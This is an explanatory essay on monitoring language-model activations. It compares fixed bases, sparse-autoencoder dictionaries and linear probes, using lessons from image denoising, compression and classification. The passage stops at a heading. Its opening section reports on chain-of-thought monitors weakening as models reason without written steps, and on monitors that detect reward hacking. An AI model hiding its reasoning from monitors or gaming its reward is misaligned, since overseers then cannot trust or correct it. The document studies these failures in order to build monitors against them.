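# Learned versus fixed bases for monitoring the internals of AI models

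## Activations, dictionaries and monitors

Activation monitoring means supervising a language model by reading the numbers it computes while producing an answer, as well as the answer itself. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each of its many layers computes a long vector of numbers for every token. A monitor reads some of these vectors while the model runs and raises an alarm when they resemble vectors that accompany, for example, deception or help with building a weapon. To do this, the monitor has to express the vectors in some set of directions. Engineers can fix the directions in advance, fit them to a large set of unlabelled vectors, or train a single direction on labelled examples. Image processing researchers faced much the same choice for decades, and their papers show when training helped and when it did not.

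### What a monitor can read

An activation is the vector of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer. In a transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude, a common place to read it is the residual stream, a running total that passes from layer to layer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write one layer as two additions to the stream h:

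h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention module (Attn) brings in information from other tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a small network that works on each token separately. Both only add to the residual stream, so its value at any layer is the token's first encoding plus everything the layers so far have added.

Most monitors read text rather than activations. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that developers typically have one AI agent monitor another by reviewing its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. This reasoning text, called the chain of thought, is useful evidence because a model often works through a hard problem in writing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers invest in monitoring it, but warns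 that this monitoring misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity may be fragile.

Later evidence supports the warning. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from an estimated six minutes or so for the best earlier model. In the technical report behind these results, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated.

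There is reason to expect this to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces the ability to reason without written steps partly to lower perplexity, meaning that the underlying model predicts text better. Developers are unlikely to stop improving text prediction. OpenAI's researchers call their measures imperfect proxies, but conclude from them that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

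Reasoning that a model doesn't write down still takes place in its activations, so they contain evidence of it, though it may be hard to read. Activation monitors can also complement text monitors. *Activation Monitoring* (2024) found that simple classifiers on activations were competitive with strong text classifiers, held up better under adversarial pressure, and made errors uncorrelated with those of the text classifiers. If two monitors each miss one harmful case in ten, and their misses are uncorrelated, together they miss one in a hundred, though acting on an alarm from either will also stop more harmless work. Companies now build activation monitors for live use. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes monitors that detect reward hacking, in which a model games the measure that scores it, in real time.

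### Bases and overcomplete dictionaries

An activation with d numbers is a point in a d-dimensional space. Strictly speaking, a basis is a set of d directions from which every vector in the space can be built as a weighted sum in exactly one way. Rubinstein, Bruckstein and Elad's survey of the signal-processing work, *Dictionaries for Sparse Representation Modeling* (2010), uses the wider term "dictionary" for any collection of elementary signals, called atoms. An overcomplete dictionary has more atoms than the signal has dimensions. People often call these dictionaries bases too, which does little harm as long as readers remember that the weighted sums are no longer unique.

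The usual reason to use more directions than dimensions for activations is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model encodes many more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. A single neuron would then help encode several unrelated concepts, and researchers have found many neurons that respond to several such concepts. The hypothesis remains unproven for large models, and Barez and colleagues point out that neurons of this kind can also arise when there are no more features than neurons.

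Another reason to distrust single coordinates is that a feature in the residual stream may lie along any direction, since no operation singles out the stream's axes. Inside an MLP, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neuron axes special. Researchers call such axes a privileged basis.

With an overcomplete dictionary, "expressing a vector" can mean two different things, which Rubinstein and colleagues call analysis and synthesis. Analysis takes the inner product of the vector with every atom. Synthesis looks for weights with which the atoms add up to the vector. Two dimensions and three atoms are enough to show the difference:

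a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (0.6, 0.8)

For example, the vector x = (3, 4) has inner products 3, 4 and 5 with the atoms a, b and c, so analysis returns (3, 4, 5), with every entry active. These numbers measure how far x points along each atom. Using them as coefficients does not rebuild x, because 3a + 4b + 5c = (6, 8), which is twice x.

Synthesis has many right answers. Both 3a + 4b and 5c equal x, and so does (3 − 0.6t)a + (4 − 0.8t)b + tc for every number t. Sparse coding chooses the answer that uses few atoms, which here is 5c, with the code (0, 0, 5). The number of atoms is awkward to minimise, so in practice people often minimise the sum of the absolute weights instead, which is 7 for 3a + 4b and 5 for 5c. If the dictionary contained only a and b, an orthogonal basis, synthesis would have only one answer, (3, 4), and analysis would return the same code.

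The choice between analysis and sparse coding can change what a monitor detects. Suppose atom b represents explosives and atom c represents school chemistry. Analysis gives explosives a score of 4, while the sparse code gives it zero. The sparse code is the better reading if the model builds each activation from a few such atoms, but otherwise a monitor that relies on the zero may miss content related to explosives.

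### Sparse autoencoders

Older methods run a separate search to find the sparse code of each vector. That is too slow for a large language model, which produces activations by the billion. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) replaces the search with a small neural network that computes the code in one pass. For an activation h, the encoder, the decoder and the training loss are

z = ReLU(Eh + β)

ĥ = Dz

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

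E is a matrix of encoder weights and β a vector of offsets. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of the sparse code z belongs to one latent, a unit of the SAE whose direction is a column of D. These columns are the atoms of the dictionary. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction error, the part of h that the code does not reproduce. The second penalises the sum of the code's entries, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. Training adjusts E, β and D together to reduce the average loss over activations from a large body of text, and it needs no labels for that text.

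The loss penalizes the sum of the entries of z rather than the number of active latents, because that number has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't reduce it. The atoms normally have to keep length one. Otherwise the network could lower the penalty by halving every entry of z and doubling every atom, without making z any sparser.

The penalty also makes the weights too small, an effect researchers call shrinkage. In the small example, with x = 5c, the best weight z on atom c minimises (5 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 5 − λ/2. With λ = 2, the weight is 4 and the reconstruction is (2.4, 3.2), a fifth too short. Newer designs avoid shrinkage by changing how a latent switches on. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and passes any value above it through unchanged. A Top-k SAE keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, with k commonly between 32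 and 150. If the encoder's rows are the three atoms, its raw values for x are 3, 4 and 5, and either a threshold of 4.5 or k = 1 yields the exact code (0, 0, 5).

Fast encoding can produce errors, though. The vector (5, 4) equals 2a + 5c, but its inner products with the atoms are 5, 4 and 6.2, and keeping the two largest gives a reconstruction of (8.72, 4.96). The encoder therefore has its own weights. With the rows (1, −0.75), (−1.33, 1) and (0, 1.25), and a plain ReLU, it codes both (3, 4) and (5, 4) correctly. But the same rows fail on atom b alone, because the latent for c also switches on. Barez and colleagues treat fast inference as the SAE's main advantage over classical dictionary learning (such as K-SVD, which alternates between finding codes and updating atoms), and note that its codes may be less sparse as a result.

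A trained SAE has thousands of unnamed latents. To interpret one, a person or an automated pipeline collects the inputs that activate it most strongly and infers a concept from them.

### Linear probes

A linear probe starts from the other end, with a concept already in hand. Someone collects examples that do and do not show the concept, records the activations, and trains a classifier of the form

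ŷ = g(w·h + β)

where w is a single direction, β an offset, and g a function that turns the score into a probability. Training picks the w and β that predict the labels best. An even simpler version skips this optimisation: average the activations of the positive examples, subtract the average of the negative ones, and use the difference as w.

A good probe shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that merely correlates with the concept in the training examples. The first limitation is often tolerable for an alarm, because its purpose is to detect rather than explain. The second is more serious, because the correlation may disappear in real traffic.

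### Three options that look alike

The three kinds of monitor differ in what they need and what they return, but they are easy to confuse because people describe all three in terms of "directions" and two of them involve training.

| | Fixed basis | Learned dictionary | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to | nothing | unlabelled activations | labelled activations |
| Typical example | single neurons, cosine waves, random vectors | sparse autoencoder | difference of two averages |
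| Output for one activation | one number per direction | a short list of atoms and weights | one score |
| Rebuilds the activation? | exactly, if the basis is complete | approximately | no |

A probe learns a single direction, which is not enough to form a basis. With w = (0.6, 0.8) and no offset, the vectors (3, 4) and (5, 2.5) both score 5, so they can't be distinguished by their scores. In the terms of the earlier example, a probe analyses the vector with a single atom, chosen because it separates two sets of labelled cases. That atom doesn't have to account for the rest of the vector.

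A basis can also be learned from unlabeled data without an overcomplete dictionary. Principal component analysis, called the Karhunen–Loève transform in signal processing, finds the orthogonal directions along which the data vary most. Rubinstein and colleagues note that it represents data more efficiently than the fixed Fourier basis by construction, but has less structure and takes more computation. They also report that the discrete cosine transform, a fixed basis of cosine waves, approximates it well on small patches of natural images.

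The options can also be combined, and for monitoring they usually are. An SAE's latents don't identify misuse until someone labels them or trains a classifier on them, and such a classifier is called an SAE probe. A classifier can also take the raw coordinates or a set of random directions as input. A fair comparison between a dictionary and a direct probe therefore uses the same labelled examples for both and changes only the classifier's input, which is either the activation itself or a sparse code of it.

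### Measuring a monitor

One measure of how well a monitor detects is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the monitor scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two harmful requests score 0.9 and 0.6, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The harmful request scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

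An operator has to choose an alarm threshold, which the AUROC does not provide. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that raise an alarm at the chosen threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector in the example catches both harmful requests and flags one harmless request in three. Raising the threshold to 0.8 removes the false positive but misses one of the two harmful requests. Even with a high AUROC, a service that handles a million harmless requests a day at a false-positive rate of 1% will produce 10,000 false alarms a day.

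Explained variance belongs to dictionaries and has nothing to do with labels. It is the share of the data's total variance that the reconstruction reproduces:

1 − (sum of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (sum of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A value of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a dictionary that always returned the average would get 0. A high value is no guarantee of a good detector, because the small part that the code leaves out may be the part that carries the warning.

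A fixed basis needs no training. A probe needs labelled examples to train and, in use, one inner product per activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs a large store of activations, a training run with several settings to tune, and an encoder pass in use. Two training runs that differ only in their random starting point can also yield substantially different dictionaries. However, an SAE may reveal concepts that nobody thought to label. When does that justify the extra data, tuning and computation over a fixed basis or a direct probe?

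## Restoring and compressing images: when trained dictionaries won

Engineers who compress or denoise photographs have been choosing between fixed and trained directions since the 1970s. They usually cut an image into small square patches and treat each patch as a vector, so an 8 × 8 pixel patch becomes a list of 64 brightness values. They then try to reproduce each vector closely from a few atoms, which is also the aim of SAE training. Their results show how much a trained dictionary can improve reconstruction, and on what kind of data.

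### Analytic transforms and trained dictionaries

An analytic transform starts from a mathematical model of the signal. The Fourier transform and its relative, the discrete cosine transform, suit smooth signals. A sudden jump produces large coefficients at all frequencies, so keeping only a few coefficients blurs the jump. Wavelets, which are short waves at many positions and scales, handle jumps better. Mathematicians proved that approximation with a few wavelets is optimal for one-dimensional signals that are smooth except at a finite number of jumps.

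Images are harder, because their jumps run along edges. Ordinary two-dimensional wavelets are no longer optimal for them, and Rubinstein and colleagues note in their survey that JPEG2000, a compression standard that uses wavelets, produces visible artefacts near edges. Curvelets, which date from 1999, improved on wavelets by modelling edges better, without any training data. They are long, thin atoms in many orientations, and they approximate smooth regions with smoothly curved edges at an essentially optimal rate, which researchers had thought possible only with atoms adapted to each image.

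Analytic transforms also tend to have fast algorithms. Software can apply the common ones to n numbers in roughly n log n steps without storing the atoms. But a transform is only as good as its model of the signal, and according to the survey, these models are too simple for most natural data. A trained dictionary is learned from examples instead of derived from a model, but it has no known structure, so software has to store it and multiply by it in full.

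The Karhunen–Loève transform, which takes its directions from the eigenvectors of the data's covariance matrix, was an early case of this trade-off. Patches of just two neighbouring pixels show why the fixed cosine transform comes so close to it on images. If both pixels have variance 1 and their correlation is ρ, the covariance matrix has rows (1, ρ) and (ρ, 1). For any positive ρ its eigenvectors are

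(1, 1)/√2, with variance 1 + ρ

(1, −1)/√2, with variance 1 − ρ

These are exactly the directions of the two-pixel cosine transform. With ρ = 0.95, the first direction accounts for 97.5% of the total variance. Training produced the fixed basis because that basis already fitted the data. On larger patches the match is only approximate, but close enough that engineers could usually skip training.

The Karhunen–Loève transform uses the same few directions for every patch. Later methods let each patch use its own selection from a larger dictionary, so training could help more. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field trained such a dictionary on patches of natural images, assuming only that the codes should be sparse. Its atoms closely resembled the patterns that simple cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond to. This was striking evidence that training can find real structure in data, but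 it didn't show that the atoms would outperform wavelets in practice.

### How K-SVD works

The best-known training method from this period is K-SVD, which Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *K-SVD*, presented as a generalisation of K-means clustering. Put the training patches in the columns of a matrix X, the atoms in the columns of D and the sparse codes in the columns of Γ. The method then tries to

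minimise ‖X − DΓ‖², with at most T nonzero entries in each column of Γ

If T is 1 and every weight has to equal 1, this is K-means, which assigns each patch its nearest atom. K-SVD allows several atoms per patch, with any weights, and alternates between two steps.

The first is sparse coding, which looks for a good code for each patch while the dictionary is held fixed. Finding the best code is computationally intractable in general, so the algorithm normally uses a greedy search called orthogonal matching pursuit. The search picks the atom with the largest inner product with the patch, computes its best weight, and subtracts the weighted atom from the patch. It then picks the atom that best matches the remainder, recomputes all the weights together, and continues until it has used T atoms or the error is small enough.

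The algorithm then updates the dictionary one atom at a time. For atom k, it takes the patches whose codes currently use that atom and subtracts the contributions of all their other atoms. The remainders form a matrix E, and the algorithm looks for a direction d and a list of weights g that make dgᵀ as close to E as possible. The product dgᵀ is a rank-one matrix, meaning that all its columns are multiples of d. The standard singular value decomposition (SVD) gives the best one. The K in the name is the number of atoms, and therefore the number of these updates in each round.

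For example, suppose three patches use the atom (1, 0), and subtracting the contributions of their other atoms leaves the remainders (3, 4), (6, 8) and (−3, −4). The best weights for that atom are 3, 6 and −3, with a total squared error of 16 + 64 + 16 = 96. The rank-one approximation replaces the atom with (0.6, 0.8) and the weights with 5, 10 and −5, which reduces the error to zero. Remainders from real patches don't lie on one line, so the update leaves some error.

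Restricting E to the patches that already use the atom keeps the codes sparse. If the algorithm included every patch, the SVD would give nearly all of them a nonzero weight. The algorithm updates the atoms one at a time, so each update uses the weights that the previous ones have just improved. When Aharon and colleagues instead updated all atoms from the same old weights, training typically took more than four times as many rounds and ended with a worse dictionary.

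After the last atom, the algorithm returns to sparse coding and repeats the cycle. Updating an atom never increases the error, and neither does the coding step if it finds the best codes. The error then settles, but possibly at a local minimum, where neither step can reduce it further even though a better dictionary exists. Aharon and colleagues reduced this problem by replacing rarely used and near-duplicate atoms with the training patches that the dictionary reproduced worst. Sparse autoencoders have the same weakness, and their training runs can also end in different dictionaries.

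An early test used a dictionary of 441 atoms, trained on 11,000 patches from face images, to compress a face image from outside the training set. Below 1.5 bits per pixel, the trained dictionary beat a cosine dictionary and a dictionary of Haar wavelets, which are simple and step-shaped, by up to 1–2 decibels. That is a large gain, but it comes from a single test image, which was a face like the training images.

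### Removing noise from photographs

Elad and Aharon ran a broader test in *Image Denoising Via Sparse and Redundant Representations Over Learned Dictionaries* (2006). They added random noise of known strength to standard test photographs and tried to recover the originals. Their method finds a sparse code for each overlapping patch of 8 × 8 pixels, adding atoms until the remaining error is about as large as the expected noise. It then rebuilds the image by averaging the overlapping reconstructions, along with a little of the noisy image. This removes noise because a few atoms can reproduce an edge or a texture but not random speckle.

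They ran the method with three dictionaries of 256 atoms each. The first was a fixed, overcomplete set of cosine waves. They trained the other two with K-SVD, starting from the cosine dictionary. The second was trained in 180 rounds on 100,000 patches from clean photographs unrelated to the test images, and the third on patches of the noisy image itself. They compared the results with those published for a leading wavelet method by Javier Portilla and colleagues, on the same images and noise levels.

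The score was the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / mean squared error)

where 255 is the largest brightness value. Averaged over all but the strongest noise levels, the wavelet method scored 34.62 dB and the cosine dictionary 34.45 dB. The dictionary trained on 100,000 clean patches did no better than the cosine one. Only the dictionary trained on the noisy image itself came out ahead, with 34.86 dB.

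The fairest comparison is between 34.45 and 34.86 dB, because only the dictionary changed. A gain of 0.41 dB multiplies the squared error by 10^(−0.041), or about 0.91, so training removed about 9% of the squared error left by the cosine dictionary. The 0.24 dB gain over the wavelet method means about 5% less squared error. Enlarging the dictionary from 64 atoms to as many as 512 hardly helped, improving the result on one image by at most 0.16 dB.

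Under strong noise, the trained dictionary lost its lead to the wavelet method. Elad and Aharon warn that these cases are hard to interpret, since software often clips brightness to the range from 0 to 255, which changes the statistics of strong noise. A loss there still makes sense, because as noise grows, the search stops earlier and each code contains fewer atoms. Small patches also don't capture the larger structure of an image, which wavelets at several scales can use.

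Even the 9% depends heavily on the choice of images. Scetbon, Elad and Milanfar (2019), in *Deep K-SVD Denoising*, compared a general K-SVD dictionary with image-specific ones on two standard collections. On 68 photographs, training on the noisy image gained at most 0.04 dB, which cut the squared error by less than 1%. On a set of 12 images at medium noise, it gained 0.24 dB on average, but three quarters of that came from "Barbara", a picture of a woman in finely striped clothes. The gain on that image was 2.16 dB, which cut the squared error by 39%. The average gain on the other eleven was 0.06 dB. Training on the image itself helped a lot when the image had an unusual, repeated texture, and otherwise made little difference.

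### Faces and galaxies

If training a dictionary helps because the images have unusual structure, it should help more with a narrow class of images than with photographs in general. Bryt and Elad (2008), in *Compression of facial images using the K-SVD algorithm*, tested this on identity photographs of 358 × 441 pixels. Each photograph takes up about 158,000 bytes uncompressed, and they wanted to reduce it to between 300 and 1,000 bytes.

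Their method finds the main features of the face and warps the image so that the eyes, nose and mouth always fall in the same places. It then halves the image's height and width and cuts it into patches of 15 × 15 pixels. Each patch position has its own dictionary of 512 atoms, trained with K-SVD on that position in 4,415 faces, so one dictionary contains only variations on a left eye and another only right nostrils. Since the sender and the receiver both have the dictionaries, a file needs only the codes and 20 bytes describing the warp.

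An atom's index takes 9 bits and its weight takes 7, before the indices are compressed further. A 630-byte file therefore has room for about 315 atoms, fewer than two per patch. At that size, a typical image among the 100 test faces had a root-mean-square error of 6.84 brightness levels out of 255. The error was 5.3 for a good case and 11.2 for a bad one. For one test face, the error fell from 10.6 at 285 bytes to 7.61 at 630 and 6.8 at 1,021.

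On average over the test faces, the trained dictionaries were more accurate than JPEG2000 at the same file size, with the largest advantage between 300 and 1,000 bytes. JPEG2000 uses about 220 bytes for a file header, a large share of such small files, but the trained dictionaries were still more accurate when Bryt and Elad excluded the header. Ordinary JPEG could not produce a 400-byte file. Ram, Cohen and Elad (2014), who introduced another method for faces, describe the performance of such specialised algorithms as "far exceeding" that of JPEG2000.

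Much of the advantage over JPEG2000 probably came from the content of each patch being known in advance, rather than from sparse coding. Bryt and Elad also built a version that replaced K-SVD with principal components but kept the alignment and the separate training for each position. It performed very well, though not as well as K-SVD.

The method also had limits. Training took 100 hours on a PC of the time, and the dictionaries occupied almost 20 megabytes. Reconstruction was poor if the software failed to find the facial features or the image wasn't a face. Bryt and Elad proposed checking for this and switching to JPEG2000 when it happened, so their specialised system needed a general, fixed one as a backup. The check is easy in compression because the sender has the original image and can measure the error directly.

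*Astronomical Image Denoising Using Dictionary Learning* (Beckouche, Starck and Fadili, 2013) reports similar gains for trained dictionaries over wavelet shrinkage, a simple method that suppresses small wavelet coefficients. The tests used three images from the Hubble Space Telescope and a simulation of cosmic strings, which are hypothetical defects left over from the early universe.

| Image | Dictionary trained on | Wavelets (dB) | Trained dictionary (dB) | Reduction in squared error |
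|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy cluster | the noisy image | 38.92 | 39.35 | 9% |
| Star cluster | the noisy image | 37.28 | 37.87 | 13% |
| Nebula | the noisy image | 33.61 | 35.24 | 31% |
| Cosmic strings | a similar clean image | 30.19 | 31.04 | 18% |

The cosmic-string result is the most relevant to monitoring because the dictionary was trained on a separate image, much as a monitor trained before use would learn from separate data. Elad and Aharon found that a dictionary trained on separate data had no advantage over cosine waves. In the cosmic-string test, the training image closely matched the test image, and the trained dictionary beat the wavelets at every noise level. However, the two methods differ in more than their dictionaries, so this comparison isolates the dictionary's effect less well than Elad and Aharon's does.

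On one galaxy cluster, an ordinary dictionary trained on similar images did worse than wavelets. Beckouche and colleagues then shifted each patch so that its brightest pixel lay in the centre, which meant the dictionary didn't need a separate atom for a star in every position. With this change, the trained dictionary did better than wavelets at all noise levels. Like the warping of faces, the shift uses human knowledge to make the data more uniform before training.

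General photographs lack that uniformity, and a fixed transform still compressed them best. In *Adaptive Image Compression Using Sparse Dictionaries*, Horev, Bryt and Rubinstein trained a new dictionary for each image and sent it along with the codes. On eight test images, their method consistently beat JPEG and in a few cases came close to JPEG2000 without matching it. The dictionary took up part of the file, so training one helped only if it shortened the codes by more than the dictionary's own size.

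### Combining a fixed transform with a learned matrix

Horev and colleagues could afford to send a dictionary at all only because they used a compact kind. Rubinstein, Zibulevsky and Elad (2010), in *Double Sparsity*, had noticed that K-SVD's atoms look surprisingly regular, as if they were themselves combinations of a few simpler patterns. They therefore wrote the dictionary as a product:

D = BA

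B is a fixed dictionary, such as cosine waves, that has a fast algorithm. Each column of the learned matrix A has only a few nonzero entries, so every atom of D combines a few atoms of B. Software can apply D using the fast transform and a multiplication by A, which takes little compute.

An ordinary dictionary of 256 atoms for 8 × 8 patches contains 64 × 256 = 16,384 learned numbers. If each atom combines six cosine waves, the dictionary needs only 6 × 256 = 1,536 learned numbers, plus a record of which waves each atom uses. With fewer numbers to fit, training needs fewer examples and is less likely to fit noise.

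The matrix A records which cosine waves tend to occur together, so a patch can be represented with fewer atoms. Any patch that D can represent is also a combination of atoms of B, but a patch that uses five atoms of D, each with six cosine waves, may need up to 30 atoms of B. That is too many for a sparse search over B to find reliably, and a code with so many atoms would also reproduce much of the noise.

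Training has to take the structure into account from the start, because training an unrestricted dictionary first and then approximating its atoms with a few cosine waves gave poor results. The adapted algorithm keeps the K-SVD cycle but requires each updated atom to be a sparse combination of atoms of B.

The compromise also allowed larger patches. An unrestricted dictionary for 64 × 64 patches, with four times as many atoms as pixels, would contain 67 million numbers. Sulam, Ophir and colleagues (2016) explain in *Trainlets* that the computation required had largely confined dictionary learning to small patches, and they present a method for larger ones.

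### What replaced K-SVD

K-SVD led in denoising only briefly. Its first successors looked for similar patches elsewhere in the image and cleaned them as a group, so that a repeated pattern helped to restore each of its copies. Then came neural networks trained end to end, which means that training adjusts every part of the system to make the final image as accurate as possible. Scetbon and colleagues report these scores on the 68 photographs at medium noise:

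| Method | Approach | PSNR (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| K-SVD | general trained dictionary | 28.28 |
| K-SVD | dictionary trained on the noisy image | 28.32 |
| BM3D | groups of similar patches | 28.57 |
| WNNM | groups of similar patches | 28.83 |
| Deep K-SVD, one pass | K-SVD's steps, trained end to end | 28.76 |
| DnCNN | neural network | 29.23 |
| NLRNet | neural network using similar regions | 29.41 |

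Deep K-SVD tests how much of the gap came from the way K-SVD trains. It keeps the patch size and the number of atoms, but replaces the greedy search with a fixed series of steps through which training can adjust the dictionary. A small network sets the strength of the sparsity penalty for each patch. Training minimises the error of the final result on pairs of noisy and clean images. With a single pass, this scored 0.48 dB higher than the general K-SVD dictionary, a reduction of about 10% in squared error. Further passes and larger patches raised the score to 29.07 dB.

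The resulting codes weren't sparse, and some used more atoms than a patch has pixels. Sparsity had been a useful assumption for training a dictionary without a specific task, but it was largely absent from the best solution once the training objective was to produce clean images. The experiment doesn't isolate the dictionary's effect, since the penalty and the averaging of patches were trainable too.

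Compression has moved in the same direction. In 2025, ISO and IEC published the core of JPEG AI, an image-coding standard built on neural networks trained end to end. These networks work on photographs in general and don't need aligned faces or a separate dictionary for each class. They require far more arithmetic per pixel than JPEG's cosine transform, and the standard provides for decoders of different complexity so that weaker devices can use it.

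### The conditions for a gain

Training a dictionary of a few hundred atoms was worthwhile when the data had regularities that the fixed transform did not capture and the training examples shared them, as with striped cloth, aligned faces and nebulae. A general collection of photographs did not meet this condition, because cosine waves already described small patches of them well. The later networks overcame this limit because they are far more flexible and can learn regularities that a short list of atoms cannot express.

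Activations meet the condition in some respects. They all come from one model and one layer, so they are a narrower class than photographs in general, although the text that produces them may vary widely. The fixed alternative is also weaker for activations. Cosine waves suit images because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values, but the coordinates of an activation have no natural order, so there is no reason to expect adjacent ones to be similar. A trained dictionary should therefore have more room to improve on a fixed basis for activations than it had for photographs.

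But all these gains are in reconstruction. K-SVD minimises squared error, and the tests scored it on squared error or a direct function of it. Even within denoising, modestly changing the training goal, from sparse codes to clean images, improved results on the 68 photographs more than fitting the dictionary to each image did. A monitor's task differs even more from reconstruction, since it has to separate harmful activations from harmless ones and does not have to reconstruct either. Image classification is a closer precedent, and the choice of dictionary mattered much less there.

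## Classifying images: when the dictionary hardly mattered

Computer vision researchers used the same kinds of dictionary to classify images as to restore them. Starting in 2011, several groups varied the dictionary, kept the rest of the classification system the same, and found that training the dictionary without labels helped surprisingly little. Training it with labels could help much more.

### Accurate codes that classify badly

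Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first is 10 for English text and −10 for French. The second is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. If all four combinations are equally common, a one-atom dictionary trained to minimise squared error will learn the atom (1, 0). This atom explains 100/101 of the variance, or about 99%, but its code contains no information about harm. The atom (0, 1) explains only about 1% of the variance but perfectly separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

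A classifier can do well with a code that reconstructs the image badly. Mairal, Bach and Ponce (2010) point out in *Task-Driven Dictionary Learning* that classification doesn't always require perfect reconstruction, as long as the code captures the features that distinguish the classes.

### Mixing dictionaries and encoders

Sparse coding had beaten simpler methods on several image benchmarks, but it was unclear whether the improvement came from its atoms or its codes. Coates and Ng (2011) separated the two in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*. They used CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel colour photographs in ten categories. Their system takes every 6 × 6 patch of an image, a vector of 108 numbers, and whitens it, rescaling the data so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. An encoder then turns each patch into a code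 over 1,600 atoms. The system averages the codes within each quarter of the image and passes the averages to a linear classifier trained on labelled images.

The simplest encoder was the soft threshold. For an atom d and a patch x, it computes

f = max(0, d·x − α)

and a second value with the sign of d·x reversed. This is analysis followed by a cut-off. In the earlier example with three atoms, the vector (3, 4) has inner products 3, 4 and 5, so a threshold of α = 2 gives the code (1, 2, 3), while sparse coding gives (0, 0, 5). The formula is also that of an SAE's encoder whose rows are the atoms and whose offsets all equal −α.

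Coates and Ng paired each way of obtaining atoms with each encoder. The table gives the percentage of images that the system classified correctly in cross-validation, with the best settings for each pair. The greedy codes come from orthogonal matching pursuit, the search that K-SVD uses.

| Source of the atoms | Soft threshold | Sparse coding | Greedy, 10 atoms | Greedy, 1 atom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
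| Random noise | 73.2 | 74.0 | 68.6 | 65.8 |
| Randomly sampled patches | 78.1 | 76.6 | 71.6 | 70.1 |
| Trained as a sparse autoencoder | 76.7 | 76.5 | 71.5 | 68.8 |
| Trained by sparse coding | 78.5 | 78.5 | 75.3 | 70.8 |
| Trained with greedy 1-atom codes | 78.9 | 78.7 | 76.0 | 71.4 |
| Trained with greedy 10-atom codes | 79.4 | 79.0 | 75.3 | 70.7 |

With the soft threshold, the best trained dictionary scored only 1.3 percentage points higher than untrained, sampled patches. The atoms of a sparse autoencoder, an older design than those now used on language models, did worse than the patches. Changing the encoder made a larger difference, moving the score of the dictionary in the last row between 70.7% and 79.4%. Training mattered more with greedy codes of ten atoms, where it added about four points in most cases.

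Accuracy on the separate test images was similar, at 79.1% for sampled patches and 80.1% for the best trained dictionary. Adding atoms raised accuracy more than training them did. Coates and Ng trained one dictionary with one-atom codes, a method similar to K-means that needs little compute, and its accuracy rose from 79.4% to 81.5% when they enlarged it from 1,600 atoms to 6,000.

Sampled patches gave the best result on NORB, a set of stereo photographs of toys against cluttered backgrounds. With sparse coding as the encoder, they reached 95.0% accuracy, higher than any previously published result, while a dictionary trained by sparse coding reached 94.1%. The soft threshold reached 93.6% at best, but that system ran in one hour on 40 processor cores, while the sparse-coding system took over seven hours on the same cores. Much of the extra time recurs with every new image, because sparse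 coding has to solve an optimisation problem for each patch.

Denil (2013), in *Recklessly Approximate Sparse Coding*, explains why so crude an encoder competes with sparse coding. Sparse coding with non-negative weights minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

The encoder computes the first step of a standard sparse coding algorithm, which starts from z = 0 and improves the code step by step. At z = 0 the slope of the first term is −Dᵀx, so a step of size 1 leads to Dᵀx, the list of inner products. The algorithm then subtracts λ from each entry and replaces negative values with zero, which gives the soft threshold, max(0, Dᵀx − λ).

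Denil also measured how well the codes reconstructed the patches, and found surprisingly little correlation with classification accuracy. The one-step codes gave the most accurate classification despite having the highest reconstruction error. Denil had chosen the settings to suit a single step, which put longer runs at a disadvantage. However, another setting that gave the lowest reconstruction error also classified less accurately than the one-step codes.

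### Untrained atoms that still come from the data

Sampled patches and random noise are both untrained, but with the soft threshold the patches scored 4.9 points higher, which is about four fifths of the gap between noise and the best trained dictionary. A dictionary can therefore be fixed and still depend on the data. Sampling involves no optimisation, but it takes the atoms from the data.

Coates and Ng suggest that a dictionary only has to cover the space of inputs roughly, so that any patch has a few atoms close to it. A random sample of patches does this automatically because it includes more of the common kinds. Noise vectors are spread evenly over all directions, including many that no real patch resembles. Whitening had already equalised the variances, so the advantage of sampled patches must come from finer structure, such as edges.

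Ten years after the 2011 methods, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (2021) described a classifier that also fills its dictionary with randomly sampled, whitened patches. It encodes each new patch by its nearest neighbours among them. Some training can still help. Denil found that clustering the patches with K-means gave uniformly better results than using them directly.

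For a monitor, the equivalent would be a dictionary filled with activations sampled from ordinary traffic. It would take almost no effort to build and would be a harder baseline to beat than random directions. Researchers have built related baselines by randomising parts of SAEs.

### Sparsity for learning and sparsity for classifying

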